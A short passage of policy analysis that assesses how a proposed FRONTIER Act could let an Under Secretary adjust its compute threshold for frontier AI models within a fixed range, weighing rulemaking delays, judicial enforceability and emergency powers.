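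Delegated updates would still be slow. If the Under Secretary took a year to propose a new threshold, answer comments and publish the result, the 180-day delay would bring the total to about 18 months, while developers release new models every few months. Officials might also choose not to act, and a court could order them only to conduct the review required every two years, not to adopt a particular threshold. Delegation therefore addresses the critics' constitutional objection better than their practical one.

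Congress could improve the FRONTIER Act by letting the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold within a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations. The existing criteria would guide the choice. The range would give courts a clear boundary to enforce and limit how far one administration could expand or shrink the category. If dangerous models came to need fewer than 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new range. The Secretary could use emergency orders against the most dangerous of these models only if section 8 were not tied to the same threshold.
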